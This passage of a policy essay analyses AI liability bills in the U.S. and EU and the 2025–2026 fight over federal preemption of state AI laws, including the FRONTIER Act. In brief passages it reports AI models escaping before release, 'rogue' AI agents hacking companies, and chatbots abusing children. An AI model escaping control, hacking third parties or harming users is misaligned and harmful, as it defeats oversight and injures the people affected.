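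Much of the dispute was about whether the state should have to wait for harm before acting. In July 2024, Anthropic asked that the bill focus on deterrence, with companies paying if a catastrophe occurred and their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil thought this inadequate because best practice in a young field may not be good enough, and a company can't pay for an extinction after it has happened. Later amendments nevertheless moved the bill toward Anthropic's position. Waiting for harm is easier to defend for discrimination, where a court can still award back pay, than for an engineered pandemic.

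The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover far more people. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a claimant could sue the developer of almost any AI system by proving one of four things:

- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- it carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system didn't live up to an explicit promise;
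- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

She would also have to prove that the failure caused her harm. Liability under the last claim is strict, so the developer could lose even if it had "exercised all possible care". To prove that a design was defective, she would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design. The court could infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects.

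The act counts financial, reputational and emotional injury as harm, and individuals could sue alone or as a group. A rejected job applicant could argue that a hiring tool was defective because a fairer design was available. But the employer would usually be liable under the act only if it had substantially modified the tool, deliberately misused it, or bought it from a developer that couldn't pay. For other claims against the employer, she would have to rely on existing discrimination law.

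Developers and deployers could not use contracts to waive these rights. Software companies can still disclaim liability in terms customers have no power to negotiate, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains, whereas courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago.

The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* welcomed the bill and cited Senate testimony from parents whose children had died after abuse by chatbots. The bill is less suited to catastrophic risk. It does not provide punitive damages for near misses. Its liability claims over a system's design depend on the system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, so they might not cover a model that escaped before release.

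### The arguments of October 2026

The summer's escapes drew Congress's attention to this gap. On October 7, Rep. Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. A hacked company like Hugging Face is the obvious example. The draft is less clearly useful to a job applicant, since a program that only ranks résumés may not be an agent.

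Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's calls for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

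The administration says it favors liability too, but under existing law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argued would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that legal experts doubted existing law was strong enough, partly because few precedents settle how a developer and a user should share the blame. A federal policy framework from earlier in the year would also have protected developers when third parties misuse their tools, according to The Fulcrum. That would rule out liability in many of the cases that worry catastrophic-risk advocates most, such as a terrorist using a model to build a weapon.

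Other Republicans have wanted new duties. The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and were preparing their own liability bills, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

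### What Europe kept and what it dropped

The European Union considered two laws, and the one that would have helped job applicants failed. The European Commission proposed that law, the AI liability directive, in 2022 and gave discrimination in hiring as an example of the harm it would cover. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

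The revised product liability directive survived, and EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, for products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

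These rules would help the family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot, because the directive covers death and medically recognized psychological harm. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not on their own create liability under the directive. A rejected job applicant must instead use equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after she has found facts that suggest discrimination.

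| | Institute's strict liability bill | Institute's product liability bill | AI LEAD Act | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Developers of any AI system; deployers in some cases | Manufacturers; importers and some other suppliers in certain cases |
| Must the claimant prove a defect or carelessness? | No | A defect | One or the other, or a broken promise | A defect, which courts may presume |
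| One suicide after chatbot conversations | Only as part of a catastrophe | Yes, if the model was defective | Yes, if a claim succeeds | Yes, if the chatbot was defective |
| A biased hiring tool | No | Probably not | Perhaps | No |

### Immunity in return for audits or published plans

Some legislators have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits in return for good conduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 covers AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in their work. A developer would get immunity only if it published a model card and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. The U.S. Senate text would still allow claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use.

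If a doctor relied on a faulty AI reading of a scan, the patient would therefore have to sue the doctor, not the developer. This makes some sense when the doctor can spot the error, but much less when the software scores thousands of patients and is slightly less accurate for Black patients, because no single doctor sees the pattern. AI ethics researchers designed model cards to expose this kind of flaw, but under the RISE Act a developer could publish one and avoid liability for the flaw.

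An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given a developer a defense against suits for personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

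Supporters of such bargains reasonably argue that a developer may welcome a clear standard if it can't predict what a jury will consider careful. The promise of liability protection could also persuade it to accept audits that no legislature will require. Catastrophic-risk advocates want audits badly enough that some might find the bargain tempting.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill does not offer that bargain, since following a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. Weil similarly objects to any rule that protects companies for following best practice. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and they have a stronger reason to act on that knowledge if they must pay for any harm. A developer with immunity has less reason to fix a danger that its auditor missed.

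AI ethics advocates have another reason to refuse immunity, which is that it would undercut their own demands. The 2023 summit communique asked for legal liability, and the Leadership Conference asked Congress in 2026 for remedies for people harmed. If passing an audit limited to catastrophic risk protected a developer from every kind of suit, victims of bias would lose their claims even though the audit did not check for bias.

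The AI LEAD Act offers a better compromise. It would let a court consider a developer's compliance with safety rules as evidence that its product wasn't defective, but the developer could still lose. Both camps could accept treating audits the same way, as long as an audit counted only in cases about harms the auditor had examined. Developers would get less certainty than they want, but an honest audit would still help them in front of a jury.

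### Slow courts and empty pockets

Garcia's case took about 15 months to settle and never reached trial, while AI companies released several generations of models. LawAI warned senators that courts, which can decide only the cases before them, may be slow to respond. Judges also can't announce a rule in advance, but Weil replies that legislatures can, so developers would know what they might owe before the first accident.

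Legislation could also partly solve the problem of companies that can't pay. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' abilities become more dangerous. An insurer that expected a large claim would charge more or refuse a policy, and without a policy the developer couldn't train or release the model. This would restrain a reckless chief executive who thought the risk was negligible. But no insurer can cover a trillion-dollar loss, and insurers would need better tests of dangerous abilities to set their prices.

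Since 1957, American law has capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident and made it easier for victims to collect. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a fund could pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt, which would appeal to people who mainly want compensation. Weil opposes a cap for AI because it would weaken deterrence, which is the main reason catastrophic-risk advocates want liability.

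Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage the research that society most needs, because a developer that investigates a danger creates documents that a plaintiff can later use against it. Better funding wouldn't solve this problem. The institute's rule on missing records partly addresses it, because a developer with no test results would look worse in court, but the rule can't make a company look for dangers that nobody has thought of. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation, with outside experts checking whether developers are investigating risks properly. Weil accepts that liability can't do everything, but in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) he rejects the view that it should merely fill gaps until regulation is in place.

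### Developers of open models

Liability would probably fall hardest on developers that let anyone download their models. They can't monitor users, block a criminal's account or recall a copy. Fei-Fei Li objected to SB 1047 partly because it could hold the original developer responsible for what other people did with a modified model.

The institute's strict liability bill would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of an open model for five years after its release. In the bill's defense, the developer chose a kind of release that it couldn't reverse, and the bill would exempt small projects. Under the more lenient product liability bill, the original developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had changed the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the change had caused the harm. But people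 routinely strip the safeguards from open models, so a developer could seldom claim that this was unforeseeable.

Even these rules could persuade a large company to stop releasing its best models openly. Many catastrophic-risk advocates would welcome that, but AI ethics researchers who value open models as a check on the biggest companies might not. The AI LEAD Act should worry those researchers more, because its definition of a developer has no minimum size and could include a volunteer who shares a small model for free. The revised EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Congress could copy this exemption without protecting a company that gives away a frontier model to win business.

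## Does the agreement hold when these measures are traded for limits on state law?

Congress can offer the measures that both camps want in exchange for preempting state law. In 2026 two House members proposed this trade in a bill that would have required audits, disclosure and incident reporting from frontier developers and stopped states from going further. If the two camps cooperate only because it is convenient, they should disagree about such a trade. Catastrophic-risk advocates could get most of their agenda from it, because the dangers they fear come from a few companies. AI ethics advocates would get much less, and they depend on the states because Congress has passed no general law on discrimination by AI.

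### The moratorium of 2025

The first federal attempt to limit state AI laws offered neither camp anything in return. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into a large budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban would therefore have covered hiring software as well as frontier models, and no federal rules would have replaced the state ones.

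More than 140 organizations, including EPIC (2025), signed a letter against it. They warned that people would be more vulnerable to existing threats, including discrimination, and to the "unpredictable safety risks" of a young industry. The digital rights group EFF objected that states had responded to AI faster than Congress and would lose the power to react to new problems.

On June 30 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children and artists' voices. The exemption applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so EPIC (2025) argued that states might still be unable to enforce them. The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition.

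Republican leaders tried again that November. They considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, according to a Center for American Progress report on AI moratoriums. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The defense bill released on December 7 did not include preemption.

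### An executive order and Colorado's retreat

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He was right. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that most states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

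Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, the broadest state law against algorithmic discrimination. The act would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent it in decisions about matters like jobs, housing and loans. This was much closer to what AI ethics advocates want than any frontier law. xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. Jung writes that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day the department intervened, and that a court order followed three days later. On May 14, 2026, before any court had decided whether the act was valid, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

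The lawsuits were not solely to blame, because Colorado legislators had already postponed the act and many businesses wanted it changed. But the episode shows that groups like EPIC have a lot at stake in the states and that their gains there are insecure, since they can lose a state law they were defending even if they defeat every preemption bill in Congress.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

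### Three years of preemption in return for federal rules

In spring 2026 Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had helped defeat the moratorium, began negotiating with Rep. Jay Obernolte, the leading House Republican supporter of preemption. On May 21 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 46 other groups urged her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws". The Future of Life Institute and Encode signed, along with Public Citizen, the American Association of People with Disabilities and TechTonic Justice, which works on the harm AI does to low-income people. The groups offered to help her write a federal baseline that left state laws alone.

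Two weeks later Trahan and Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal rules for frontier AI in return for the three-year ban on state laws about AI development. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI.

More than 130 groups rejected this distinction in a June 18 letter that Demand Progress published. They argued that the only reliable way for a company to stop a model from doing something dangerous is to train it differently, and training is development. Their examples included a model that helps someone build a bioweapon and an algorithm that denies loans on the basis of race. A state that banned either result would arguably be regulating development, so the draft threatened the laws each camp cared about.

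Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", reached a similar conclusion in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He pointed out that courts usually look at what a state law does and not just at its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect gave slaughterhouses an order that federal law did not let states give. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, California's training data law and even Colorado's weakened replacement. It might also override state laws on chatbots and child safety.

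The letter's signers also thought the clause could deter states from enforcing their laws even without a court ruling. An attorney general with a small budget might never bring a case if it meant years of litigation against very rich companies. Colorado's quick decision to pause enforcement makes this fear plausible.

Much of the criticism concerned what the draft left out. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable" (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026)). J.B. Branch of Public Citizen listed housing and employment discrimination, consumer fraud and AI companions among the omitted subjects (Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*). Ben Winters, who had spoken for EPIC in 2023 and now worked for the Consumer Federation of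 America, said the draft would let AI companies do what they wanted "with impunity" (*CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026)).

More than 200 state lawmakers from both parties opposed the draft in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported.

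Bullock, who worries mainly about catastrophe, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, mostly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules that no state agency has the staff to match. He still judged it "net-negative as written", mainly because it would block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the dangers may be greater and harder to deny. Catastrophic-risk advocates therefore had their own reason to defend state power, apart from any loyalty to civil rights groups.

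He expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois. He called such a replacement "one-to-one preemption".

### What Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar

The sponsors moved toward those terms in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 without the earlier rule about development. Section 9 would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies that deploy AI and people who use it, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases.

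| Proposal | State rules it would override | Federal rules in exchange | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Nearly all rules specific to AI, for ten years and later five | None | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Rules specifically regulating the development of any AI model, for three years | Frontier disclosure, incident reporting, audits and limited whistleblower protection | The sponsors rewrote it |
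| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers in three areas, with no end date | Frontier disclosure, incident reporting and audits | Pending in committee |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | An updated version of the FRONTIER Act | Summary published, full text to follow |

The clause is narrower, but parts of it are unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wrote that the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws", which suggests that older ones might survive. According to the sponsors' summary, however, the clause targets the three existing state frontier laws. A judge might have to decide whether "new" means later than the federal act or additional to it.

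The second ambiguity matters more to AI ethics advocates. Suppose a state required vendors of hiring software to have an independent auditor check for racial bias. A vendor that had built its own model could argue that it was an AI developer and that the state was requiring it to undergo third-party auditing. That argument should fail, because the sponsors' summary appears to confine all three areas to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. But Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting flaws could extend the clause to state laws on AI's safety for patients and consumers.

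Carson also objected to the timing. Preemption would begin immediately, while the private market for federal verification would take years to develop. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, Illinois might have to cancel the audits it plans to start in January 2028, and the new under secretary could take 180 days just to write the licensing rules for federal verifiers. The preemption would also never expire, whereas the June draft had limited it to three years.

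In *Congress moves at tech pace*, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy also points out that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, perhaps on the free speech grounds that xAI has raised against California's training data law, the ban on state rules could remain with nothing to replace them. Parshall thinks one sentence would fix this. The bill also drops all of the draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could be fired for reporting an incident to the under secretary.

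### Who accepted preemption, and on what terms

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, changed its position most clearly. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause reached too far, then backed the FRONTIER Act once the clause covered only the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, presents the narrower clause as a direct result of the group's criticism. Public Knowledge works on consumer injury, so at least one organization on the AI ethics side, broadly defined, accepted preemption. But it gave up little of its agenda, because states would keep their authority over privacy and consumer protection.

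Specialists in frontier AI were even more positive. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it meaningfully better than the draft, though he said important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. These comments come from *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Such a document can be expected to collect praise, but none of the nine organizations it quotes is a civil rights group.

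Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set out the most detailed terms. In its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball would allow preemption only if a federal law had already met several conditions, including mandatory government standards, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent checks. Even then, Congress could displace state law only on the specific function it had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

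Under those terms, ARI could get a strong federal regime without taking away any of a rejected job applicant's rights. The FRONTIER Act doesn't meet them, because a developer could still decide whether to release a dangerous model unless the commerce secretary intervened.

There is no sign that EPIC, AI Now or the Leadership Conference accepted preemption in any form. A week before the FRONTIER Act appeared, the Leadership Conference told Congress that it wanted no preemption language at all. Bargaining seems to explain this position better than the content of Section 9, which would leave most civil rights law alone. The bill offers these groups almost nothing, so they have no reason to accept even minor limits on state law. They may also fear that Congress will feel less pressure to pass a second AI law after passing one, and that allies who have got their frontier rules will lose interest.

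Catastrophic-risk advocates have more to lose if no bill passes. A staff member of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the group has "a direct stake in seeing Congress act". Bullock warned that without legislation, national security officials would keep handling dangerous models case by case, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. AI ethics advocates have less reason to hurry, since the bill would do nothing for the people waiting for their help.

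### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of preemption say companies need to know which rules apply to them. Trahan wanted to give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", and her cosponsor Scott Peters contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Earlier, in January 2026, a coalition had asked for temporary preemption to provide "a single, predictable standard for critical economic activity" while Congress worked on a lasting framework (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

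The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that, through 2035, preemption of the states' AI rules would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), some $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so almost the whole estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

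Opponents answer that the patchwork hardly exists. The signers of the June letter wrote that states had passed very few regulatory bills and had made them "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". This is mostly true for frontier models, because the three state laws are very similar. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can meet them all by following the shortest, and the companies involved can afford the legal work.

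State laws on hiring tools, chatbots and deepfakes vary much more, and a small company that sells in every state could reasonably complain about that. But the FRONTIER Act leaves those laws in place. The best argument for a single rulebook therefore supports a much broader clause than the one in the bill, and the $600 billion estimate is a poor guide to what Section 9 would save.

Bullock offers a stronger case for federal rules on frontier AI. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards that barely exist yet, and it gives no agency explicit power to write them. A federal department could write them and draw on national security expertise that a state lacks. This is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't justify preempting state laws. The remaining argument for preemption is that a bill without it might not have passed, because most Republicans in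 Congress and the White House have wanted it.

### Saying no together

The two camps have opposed broad preemption more firmly than they have supported any of the measures they both favor. AI Now, Data & Society and the Alliance for Secure AI all signed the June 2026 letter, but the three did not appear together on the September letter on audits or in the campaign for published whistleblowing policies. Opponents from both camps also resisted several versions of the preemption clause in just over a year.

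In June, the main catastrophic-risk organizations rejected the draft, even though it offered them federal audits, disclosure and incident reporting. Their refusal is better evidence of agreement than the number of signatures, because it meant passing up measures they wanted. They had reasons of their own, as Bullock's objection about future state laws shows, but they also said publicly that consumers and children would lose protection. No other group on either side has come as close to giving up something it wanted while defending the other side's interests.

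Opposition is also easier to organize. Supporters of an audit have to agree on what the auditor checks and who pays for it, while opponents of a clause only have to reject the same text. Here the alliance does resemble the residents in Sunstein's example, who back one speed limit for different reasons. The signatories also changed between letters. The Future of Life Institute and Encode signed the May letter but not the June one, while AI Now did the reverse.

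The alliance also weakened as soon as the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Within a week of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Encode was praising its direction, while civil rights groups either said nothing or remained opposed to any preemption. An even narrower clause, with a start date tied to the federal rules and an end date, might have won the support of most catastrophic-risk advocates and left AI ethics advocates to oppose it alone.

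### Trahan's floor

Trahan has since proposed a version that may avoid that split. On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", meaning the act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave stronger ones in place. The 130 groups in June and the September letter had both asked for almost exactly this.

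If the federal act required a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, a state could demand one within 24 hours but could not let companies wait 15 days. Catastrophic-risk advocates would get their national minimum and could still seek stricter rules in California or New York. AI ethics advocates would no longer have to worry that a vendor could use the act to escape a stricter state audit, but the act would still give them no federal rules on discrimination.

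Some state laws would be hard to rank as stricter or weaker than the federal act. A state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only after a death, would be stricter on speed and weaker on scope. If Congress told courts to compare the laws provision by provision, the state's deadline might survive alongside the broader federal definition. If courts had to compare whole laws, a company could argue that the state law was weaker overall and avoid the shorter deadline. The act's full text was not yet available when Trahan published her summary, according to Targeted News Service.

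A federal floor also gives the industry little of what it has asked for, since companies would have to follow both the federal act and any stronger state law. Broadband Breakfast asked whether the trade association would accept a floor at all.

LegiScan listed the introduced bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless the current one votes on it first. A Democratic majority could then pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes, but it would need some in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump, whose administration has called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could also veto it. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though they think a federal standard is now possible.
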